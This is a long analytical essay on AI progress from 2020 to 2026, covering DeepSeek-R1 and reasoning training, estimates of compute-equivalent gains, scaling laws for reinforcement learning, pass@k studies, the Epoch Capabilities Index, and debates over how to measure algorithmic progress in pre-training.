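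In one run the learned helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell, so DeepSeek used learned rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) argues that these rewards were feasible only because the earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning robust.

The next table compares R1 with the full version of o1 from December 2024. Guo and colleagues took the o1 scores from OpenAI's official reports.

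| Test | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 39.2% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.9% | 59.1% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 759 | 1134 | 2061 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 38.8% | 42.0% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.2% | 24.9% | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 improved most over V3 on tasks where DeepSeek could check answers quickly and automatically. It improved much less at fixing software faults, and DeepSeek says it had done little reinforcement learning on that task because each attempt took so long to test. Test questions may have leaked into the pre-training text, but R1 also solved 75% of AIME 2025, which was held after R1 was trained, compared with 80% for o1 and 22% for DeepSeek-V3.

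### How soon others had it

Moonshot AI's Kimi team published *Kimi k1.5: Scaling Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* in January 2025, the same month as DeepSeek-R1, according to the reference list of *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen team released a preview of its reasoning model QwQ-32B in 2024 and the full version in March 2025. The preview solved 50% of AIME 2024 in DeepSeek's tests. By May, other projects had trained open models to reason, including DAPO, Logic-RL and SimpleRL-Zoo, all cited in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025).

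The later projects could copy R1, so their success is weak evidence about how hard the idea was to find. The Kimi and DeepSeek results are stronger evidence, because neither team could have reproduced the other's work within weeks. But both knew from o1 that the approach worked, and that may have been the most valuable thing to know. DeepSeek had GRPO seven months before o1, and the Allen Institute had verifiable rewards two months after it, so the method was probably within reach of several groups. Without OpenAI, the result might have come half a year or a year later, but that is a guess, and it depends on whether anyone else would have paid for long training runs without knowing they would work.

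### Why 2024

One explanation for the timing is that base models first had to be good enough to solve some hard problems by chance. The model learns only from groups of answers that include both right and wrong ones. If it solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 answers includes a success 1.6% of the time. That rises to 15% if it succeeds once in a hundred tries, and to 93% if it succeeds 15.6% of the time, which was R1-Zero's starting accuracy on AIME. Real problems vary in difficulty, so some never yield a success even at these average rates. Still, a modest improvement in the base model can make a new set of questions useful for training.

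GPT-2's failure under STaR fits this account, as does an experiment in which Guo and colleagues applied the R1-Zero recipe, with similar settings, to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. It reached 47.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero, which started from the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The same Qwen model reached 72.6% when they trained it on R1's written solutions instead, so it could learn the skill from examples but did not develop it through reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning also took relatively little compute. R1 and R1-Zero together took 147,000 GPU hours, about a twentieth of DeepSeek-V3's training.

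But base-model quality cannot be the whole explanation. PaLM solved more than half of the GSM8K school math problems in 2022, and GPT-4 solved 52.9% of the MATH problems in 2023, so models that produced plenty of chance successes existed at least a year before o1. OpenAI may have spent much of that year developing o1.

Developers also had to let models write at length. DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero up to 64 times as many tokens per answer as it had allowed its mathematics model a year earlier, and it needed software that could generate millions of such answers. Researchers had put much of their effort into judging individual steps, whereas R1-Zero's reward checked only the result. A well-funded laboratory in 2023 could have had the three things that Guo and colleagues list as the keys to drawing out what a pre-trained model can do, namely hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute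 for reinforcement learning.

### New algorithm or known method

Little in the algorithm was new. Updating a network in proportion to the rewards of its random choices goes back at least to a 1992 paper on "connectionist reinforcement learning". PPO added clipping in 2017, RLHF had penalized drift from the original model since 2019, and STaR had already used final answers to measure success. GRPO's group average was a useful way to save computation, but tuned PPO nearly matched its results.

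The discovery was that this known method, applied to a strong enough base model that is allowed to write at length, produces long, self-correcting chains of thought without human examples of them in post-training. Like chain-of-thought prompting, this depended on models that scaling had already produced, and supporters of the pure-scaling view can fairly cite the 32-billion-parameter result.

But extra compute did not have the same effect on a model whose reasoning had not been trained. When GPT-4o answered each AIME question 64 times and the majority answer was used, its accuracy rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Separate attempts cannot build on one another, and a model that rarely reconsiders tends to repeat its mistakes. Reinforcement learning was as necessary as scale for this ability, since DeepSeek-V3 already had the parameters, pre-training and ordinary post-training but solved only half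 as many AIME problems as R1-Zero.

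## How much reasoning training added, 2024 to 2026

R1 scored far above DeepSeek-V3 in mathematics, but that lead doesn't show how much ordinary scaling would have produced the same improvement. In August 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI tried to estimate this for models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Ho and Berg's estimate

One study fitted an S-shaped curve to a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, to predict a benchmark score from pre-training compute. It then paired a reasoning model with the ordinary model it was probably developed from, such as o1 with GPT-4o. The curve showed how much pre-training compute would match o1's score, which gave the compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o.

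On GPQA Diamond, the doctoral-level science questions, the gain was about 9. Ho and Berg think the reasoning training added less than 20% to the training compute. They repeated the calculation on the hardest MATH problems and on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice competition problems, and then for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate near 10. They think this is plausibly larger than the transformer's gain, at least on these tests.

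The method becomes unstable at high scores. If a fitted standard logistic curve gives 50% at GPT-4o's compute and 76% at nine times as much, going from 50% to 52% takes 1.2 times the compute, while going from 95% to 97% takes 2.8 times. A few lucky answers near the top of a benchmark can double the estimated gain.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without a long chain of thought, so Ho and Berg could compare the gain in each mode. They attributed roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking, which for a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3 from each. But even without extended thinking, 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, so part of the gain credited to training came from longer answers. Extended thinking multiplied the token count by a further 10 to 20.

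Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain. They had few data points, some test questions may have leaked into training text, and the pairings are guesses, since o3 may have been built on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. They also ignored other improvements in method, which probably makes the gain look too small. Newer models in a family have better methods as well as more compute, so the curve overstates the effect of compute. Where the estimated gain is very large, the hypothetical pre-training run would be impossible, because there isn't enough text for it.

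DeepSeek's models were left out partly because DeepSeek-V3 had learned from the output of an early version of R1, which was built on an older base model. If so, the gap between V3 and R1 may understate how much reasoning training added.

About 10% of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and most of the others improved by more than 5 percentage points. Reasoning models barely gained on GeoBench, which involves identifying where a photograph was taken, or on Lech Mazur's Writing benchmark for short fiction. Ho and Berg suggest that fiction is hard to score automatically and that GeoBench may depend more on vision, though reasoning models did well on AidanBench, which tests open-ended creative answers. Benchmarks also tend to use tasks whose answers a program can check, so gains in everyday work could be smaller than these.

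### Who pays for the gain

Reasoning models are expensive to run, and a compute-equivalent gain leaves out that cost. Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from chains of thought about 30 times as long. Training these models cost perhaps 1% more, but users or developers pay for the longer chains with every answer.

Whether reasoning training is cheaper than more pre-training depends on how much people use the model, as an invented example shows. A model costs 100 units to pre-train and 100 units to run over its lifetime. Reasoning training adds 1 unit and multiplies the running cost by 30, for a total of 3,101. If ten times the pre-training compute would give the same ability, the model would be about 3.2 times as large under the Chinchilla rule and would cost 1,000 to train and 316 to run, or 1,316 in all. If people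 used the model a tenth as much, reasoning would be cheaper, at 401 against 1,032. Ord notes that the leading developers already spend more on running models than on training them.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains come largely with longer output but disputes that the cost burden lasts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months. Epoch very roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold per year. It also warns that small models trained on larger ones' answers do disproportionately well on benchmarks, which may make the trend look faster than it is. Even with falling prices,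 users who want the newest ability without waiting still pay for the long chain of thought.

### Returns to more reinforcement learning

Ord also asks how far developers can scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 announcement included two charts of accuracy on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used per answer. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but Ord reads both as covering a factor of 100. Over that range, longer thinking raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

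Ord reasons that at half the slope, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart fits this, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Up to GPT-4, each numbered GPT model used about 100 times the pre-training compute of the one before. Ord uses estimates that 1,000 times the compute per answer is worth about as much as one of these steps. At half the slope, matching a step would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

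Developers could accept poor returns while this training used a tiny share of total compute. Ord illustrates this with o1 and o3, where ten times the reinforcement learning might have raised total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pre-training. In July 2025 a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. At that level, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one more jump after GPT-5 without a large increase in total compute.

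The figure of a million is much less certain than the direction of the argument, because it rests on slopes read off a few points, where small reading errors matter. Taken literally, a rise of 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute implies that a 60-point rise takes about 4,300 times the compute, not 10,000. Epoch adds that better training recipes can change the slope, citing experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

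Khatri and colleagues, mostly working at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU hours looking for a scaling law for this kind of training. They fitted the model's pass rate R on held-out problems after compute C with

R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. With invented values of R₀ = 0.20, A = 0.60, B = 1 and C_mid = 5,000 GPU hours, the pass rate is 0.40 after 5,000 hours, 0.56 after 50,000 and just under 0.60 after 500,000. The last tenfold increase in compute therefore adds only about 3 percentage points.

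Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 GPU hours of their largest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the result at 100,000. Researchers can therefore forecast the results of reinforcement learning from smaller runs, much as they can for pre-training. But the forecasts were for problems from the same collection as the training set, and Khatri and colleagues leave open how well the gains carry over to other tests.

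Most changes to the training recipe affected how fast a model approached its performance ceiling, but a few raised the ceiling. One of these was a change in numerical precision. The chips that generate answers run different software from the chips that train on them, and the two compute slightly different probabilities. Computing the final token scores in 32 bits reduced this mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, though it made little difference once the rest of the recipe was in place. A difference in ceilings is the kind of evidence that would support the new-ideas view, because more compute cannot remove it. The size of the starting model also mattered, as a larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

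### New abilities or better odds

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve problems it never could before, or only make it more likely to find solutions it could already reach. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts, and after training it solves the first in 60% of attempts and the second in none. Its pass@1 rises from 10% to 30%, but its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

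Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but their base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries than its trained version did. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' results, because in most of the hard cases that the researchers checked by hand, the base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning.

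The base model also assigned quite high probability to the trained model's answers, though this test covered only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on R1's written solutions beat its base model at every k, so imitating a stronger teacher did add something.

One reason is that a model learns nothing from a question in reinforcement learning when every answer it samples is wrong. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They identified problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points above the base models', while ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points below. The teacher supplied what the model was missing, so the result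 agrees with Yue and colleagues more than the paper's title suggests.

The newest experiments had mixed results. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. In most cases, and especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model almost always failed, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on one programming benchmark.

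Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in 16 answers per question from each model. The trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model, 2.66 against 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of items, while 11 of the trained model's used a faster binary search.

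However, sixteen samples are too few to show that a strategy is new. If a model uses a strategy in 5% of its answers, there is a 44% chance that none of 16 answers will use it. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can widen coverage as well as narrow it, without adding new strategies.

For a user, the difference may matter less than it sounds. A correct answer somewhere among 256 attempts is useful only if it can be identified, which is easier for a programmer with a good set of tests than for a doctor with a diagnosis. The experiments used small models by current standards, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. Khatri and colleagues trained for much longer but reported average pass rates, which don't settle the question.

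### A break in the Capabilities Index

If reasoning training was a large advance, it should be visible in a broad measure of progress. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from Epoch AI, describes an index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI calculates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, but warns that the data from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a similar but smaller acceleration, of 40%, in the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. The research group METR measures that length by how long the tasks take a skilled person.

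The April 2024 breakpoint is hard to attribute to reasoning training because it comes five months before o1-preview. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post, dates the faster METR trend to February or March 2024 and points out that several models without built-in chains of thought lie on it. Epoch AI dates the METR break to October, so the estimate varies by more than half a year depending on the method. Epoch's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that a single breakpoint is a simplification. If progress actually jumped in September, a fitted line with one bend could easily place the bend too early.

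Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted separate trend lines to reasoning and ordinary models, which allowed for a jump between them. Separate lines fitted best on three of the four measures, showing a jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. On the fourth, WeirdML, progress did not speed up. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

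In the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning in post-training, used more compute per answer, and had their models produce reasoning tokens, so the index cannot separate the effects of these changes. The three measures that sped up also draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers concentrated their efforts.

In data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds a rise of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for ordinary ones. The 2026 records stayed close to the line:

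| Record model | Release | Score | Trend at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 157.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |

Epoch fitted the line to these same models, so the close match is partly automatic. The rate of increase is a better check. From December to June the record rose at about 15 points a year, the pace Epoch had estimated from data that ended in 2025. No model set a record between June and the end of August, but a longer gap in early 2025 did not interrupt the trend.

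These figures measure the pace of progress. Ho and Berg's calculation has become hard to repeat for newer models because it requires an ordinary model to compare with each reasoning model, and Epoch counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model.

### How large, how sudden, how new and how soon

If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a tenfold gain equals about 1.6 years of growth, and Ho and Berg's full range equals zero to a little over three years. The trend line for reasoning models starts in September 2024, about 5 points above the line for other models. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the old rate, far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

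The change of slope is more unusual. A single improvement in method would normally produce one jump, but the index rose at more than twice its old rate for almost two years. Cheap scaling probably explains much of this. By Ord's estimate, developers increased reinforcement-learning compute about a millionfold by October 2025 while at most doubling the cost of training. The method was new, but the gains came partly from adding compute to it, so they fit both the breakthrough view and the incremental one. Ord's argument implies that the pace should fall once developers can no longer add compute so cheaply. It had not fallen by June 2026, though better recipes and larger base models may have kept it up.

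The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning training added abilities that scale alone would not have. In mathematics, experiments on small models mostly show that it made them more likely to find solutions the base model could already produce. The case is stronger on long tasks, since Epoch wrote in its reply to Ord that reinforcement learning let models do many METR tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of thinking time. More pre-training might have added some of the same abilities, but a large enough run could have needed more text than exists.

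Without OpenAI, other laboratories would probably have developed reasoning training within a year of o1. Growth in compute would have taken 1.6 years to match the central estimate of the gain, so the field would probably still have reached this level sooner through reasoning training than through pre-training alone.

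## Measuring algorithmic progress in pre-training, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, researchers have tried to measure the combined effect of improvements in pre-training methods. Their estimates differ widely, mostly because the measured improvement depends on which old method is the baseline and how much compute both methods get.

### Matching AlexNet

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early study from OpenAI, measured how much compute later image-recognition networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Hernandez and Brown compared about a dozen later designs, mostly by retraining them from public code, and counted the operations each used to reach that accuracy. By 2019 the most efficient design needed a forty-fourth of AlexNet's compute, with 22 times fewer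 passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass. Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made chips only 11 times as efficient over the same period.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the performance target. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping it there would have cut the measured efficiency gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) calculates that the estimated pace could vary about tenfold between an easy target and a difficult one. An easy target makes new methods look less valuable because an old method can reach it with some extra compute.

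Doubling every 16 months means growing 1.68 times a year, the 2020 figure Amodei cited. His starting point therefore seems to have been image recognition, not language models.

### The augmented scaling law

For language models, Ho and colleagues mostly relied on published results. They collected perplexity scores for 231 models on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of English text. Of these, 103 were transformers and most of the rest were recurrent networks.

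They then modified Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law so that parameters and training tokens become more productive every year:

L = A / (N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D · e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, Y the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. The rates a and b describe how fast better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. Because compute is proportional to N times D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b. If better methods made each parameter 1.35 times as effective and each token twice as effective every year, effective compute would grow 2.7-fold a year, and the compute needed for a given loss would halve every 8.4 months.

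That is also the central estimate from the data, but the uncertainty around it differs between versions of the paper. The March 2024 preprint gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months, which Epoch AI's summary repeats. The NeurIPS version gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. Anson Ho explained in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI that the wider interval comes from updated data, and that a bug Parker Whitfill found in the code barely changed the numbers. Ho gives the same range in the essay, expressed as 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, but calls it a 95% interval.

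Extrapolated over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that better methods improved models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Actual compute grew about a million-fold, so it accounts for a little under two thirds of the combined growth, measured in doublings. Ho and colleagues warn that they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold between any two models in their data.

The paper's other estimate, that scaling produced 60–95% of the improvement, comes from Shapley values, a game theory technique that averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could have been introduced. Better methods account for about 41% of the improvement in perplexity between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, and about 7% between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3.

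Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's share by assuming that transformers reduce loss by a fixed percentage relative to other networks. The best fit was 4.6%, equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. They did not control for text length, although transformers may gain more on long texts.

### Whitfill's objection

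The formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this is false, and that laboratories decide how much to spend partly based on how good their methods are.

Suppose one laboratory has excellent methods and another has poor ones, so the second needs ten times the data to reach the same loss. A fit that assumes equal methods will show almost no benefit from the extra data, and will therefore attribute too much of the improvement over the years to better algorithms. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, it will attribute too little. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 93% in the first situation and 16.5% in the second.

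Whitfill suspects that the bias overstates progress. The exponent β, which describes how quickly the loss falls as data increases, is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate of progress is divided by β, so it could be about nine times too high. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

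The factor of nine is probably too large, though. Whitfill calls it a first-pass estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues' own value for β was 0.28, which would make the factor seven. Ho and colleagues' preferred formula has no minimum loss, which tends to lower the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues, who also left out the minimum, found an exponent of 0.095 for data. If the rate were nine times too high, the 22,000-fold gain over nine years would shrink to about threefold, less than most estimates of the transformer's contribution alone.

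Other estimates from published models are no more certain. Ho's essay for Epoch AI lists annual estimates of about 3-fold from Whitfill and two colleagues, 6-fold from Ho and colleagues in 2025, and a median of 16-fold from Aaron Scher. The ranges around them run from 2-fold to 200-fold. Whitfill argues that his objection applies to almost all studies of this kind because nobody assigned compute to the laboratories at random, but experiments avoid this problem.

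### Taking a modern transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one modern component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. They then measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern component | Replaced with | Gain from the modern one |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each operation | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
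| AdamW optimiser | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sine and cosine formula of 2017 | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

The gains from individual components did not multiply. If they had, reverting four components together would have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55. The measured reduction was a factor of only 1.33 using lines fitted to models of several sizes, and 2.7 using individual training curves. Gundlach and colleagues compare reverting a component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than the original Model T because its other parts no longer suit the engine, so this test would overrate the modern engine.

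The models in these tests were tiny. The target loss was 5.3, which is equivalent to choosing among 200 equally likely tokens. At this scale the modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Even with generous allowances for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better tokenisers, the total gain was about 76-fold, far below 22,000.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to about 20 and 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law to the best results of each family. They set the minimum loss at 1.9 and found:

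transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Ten times the compute therefore removes about 19% of the transformer's avoidable loss but only 14% of the LSTM's. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM by about 2.4. The gain was 7.9 for the smallest models and, based on the fitted lines, about 77 for the training runs of 2017.

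An early transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one, so the later components seem to give roughly the same gain at all sizes. The Chinchilla correction, however, gives a larger gain at large budgets.

Extended to a typical notable model of 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the estimates in the revised text of the paper are:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in doublings |
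|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan's division of compute | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's division to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Later components and mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes | About 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisers or many small improvements could make up the difference. An earlier version of their paper extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP and put the total above 20,000, according to Ho's essay for Epoch AI. That total seemed to explain the estimate almost completely, and some commentary still assumes that the paper does so.

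The study explains how Ho and colleagues could credit the transformer with a gain of only 7.2. Their formula gave transformers and recurrent networks the same exponents, so the transformer's advantage could hardly grow with scale. The advantage did grow in the data, but because models were also getting larger every year, the formula could attribute that growth to the passing of time. They had tried formulas with changing exponents, which fitted nearly as well, so their data could not show which kind of formula was right. Epoch AI's later study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, had too few models at different scales to test this either.

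### Fast progress or none

If efficiency gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers with a fixed design and compute that grows 4.1-fold a year. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises 63% a year, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. The starting value of 1,000 in the table is invented.

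| Year | Compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over an ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 2 | 17 | 2,660 | 2 |
| 3 | 69 | 4,330 | 2 |

Nobody invents anything in these three years, yet the methods improve more than fourfold when measured against LSTMs. A forecaster who expects the third column to keep rising will be right, but a laboratory that already uses transformers gains nothing from that rise beyond the benefit of the extra compute.

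One commenter on Steven Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* doubted that Ho and colleagues had made this mistake, because their data contain many models published after 2018 at different dates and scales. If later models had been no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should have found no progress. That is right in principle, but the commenter added that date and compute rose together so closely that the estimates are very noisy.

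These results can be read as support for pure scaling, because most measured algorithmic progress came from increased compute, or for new ideas, because a single idea became more valuable as compute budgets grew. If an LSTM needed 352 times the compute in 2023, making up the difference would have taken more than four years of growth in those budgets.

### Extrapolating to 10²² FLOP

The argument's main weakness is that it extrapolates far beyond the scale of its experiments. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, as Ho noted in his essay for Epoch AI, while the 352-fold gain applies at more than 100,000 times that amount. Whether gains depend on scale might differ at that larger size.

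The fits are tight within the measured range, but small errors in the exponents greatly change estimates so far outside it. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the lines fixed at the losses measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total gain then ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the conclusion about where the gains came from is more reliable than the estimate of their size.

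The size of the gap also depends on the choice of LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain one-layer network of a kind available in 2012. They also tested a two-layer LSTM, which did worse at every size, but left out later variants such as xLSTM. Google's improved LSTM of 2018 matched the transformer in translation with about as many operations, which suggests that a better recurrent baseline would have narrowed the gap. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they found little research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas the field has spent years learning to scale transformers.

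Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had already proposed this distinction in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They called a method "compute-dependent" if it helps little or does harm at low compute but helps a lot at high compute. They classed the transformer, mixture-of-experts and attention to selected tokens as compute-dependent, and rotary position encoding, layer normalisation and FlashAttention as "compute-independent". When they trained small GPT-style models at two sizes, the compute-independent methods together gave a gain of up to 3.5×. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and had little net effect on the larger one.

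That pattern fits the theory, but both sizes were too small to show the large gains the theory predicts. Sanderson and colleagues used the 2017 translation results to estimate a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer. Both ends of that range come from comparisons with the convolutional ensembles, so it is probably too high for single models.

A real dependence on scale could also have more than one explanation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has mostly favoured large runs, but suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because budgets were growing. If so, researchers with a fixed budget might have found other methods that help at small scale, and the experiments cannot show how good those would have been.

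### Did the transformer break the trend?

If the transformer was a breakthrough, one might expect the perplexity of the best language models to have dropped suddenly around 2017. Participants in an online debate about the pace of AI research disagreed over whether it did. One of them wrote that a graph of perplexity over time shows basically no jump when transformers appear, only a possible change of slope, which a change in measurement method might have caused. He estimated that the slope changed by less than a factor of two and thought that transformers had mainly been better at using the compute that developers were beginning to buy.

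Others objected that language models had not improved predictably with scale before the transformer, despite many attempts. Baidu's 2017 experiments are evidence against this, because they found power laws for LSTMs. Another participant distinguished continuity of performance from continuity of design. A new design often starts worse than the old one, and people switch when it becomes slightly better, so progress looks smooth even though the technology has changed completely.

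The measurements fit a change of slope better than a jump. The 4.6% reduction in loss that Ho and colleagues estimate would be hard to see on a noisy graph. Gundlach and colleagues found an advantage that grows with compute, which would show up as a steeper line rather than a step. The break that Ho and colleagues found at 2017 is consistent with this. The transformer was therefore not a breakthrough if that means a jump above the past trend, though its effect over the next six years may have been very large.

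### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

Byrnes's essay is an attempt to sort out what people mean by algorithmic progress. Byrnes doubts that methods have improved several-fold every year, and he divides the improvements into five kinds:

| Kind | Examples | His estimate of the size |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Network design, optimiser | The transformer, the Chinchilla correction, and perhaps 10-fold since 2018 from everything else |
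| Longer texts | Attention that needs less memory | Very important, but he cannot quantify it |
| Optimisations for particular hardware | FlashAttention, fewer bits | Large at first, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written and model-written text | Important, but he cannot quantify it |
| Changes that are not efficiency | RLHF, long reasoning, images | Not applicable |

The 10-fold figure is roughly the product of about 3 for mixture-of-experts, at most 1.5 for the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for those they did not. Over eight years, that is roughly 30% a year. Saving memory matters because the stored keys and values fill the chip's memory on long texts. In 2019 developers found that attention heads could share keys and values with some loss of quality, and later designs recovered most of that loss.

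Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train. Karpathy estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or a halving every nine months, which looks like Ho and colleagues' result. But Byrnes suggests that the fall could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisations and 8 from better data.

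He chose these factors to multiply to 600 and says he did not check them in detail, so the exercise shows only that his account is possible. If the factors are right, algorithms and data together improved 40-fold, halving the compute needed for a given performance every 16 months, and algorithms alone improved 5-fold, halving it every three years.

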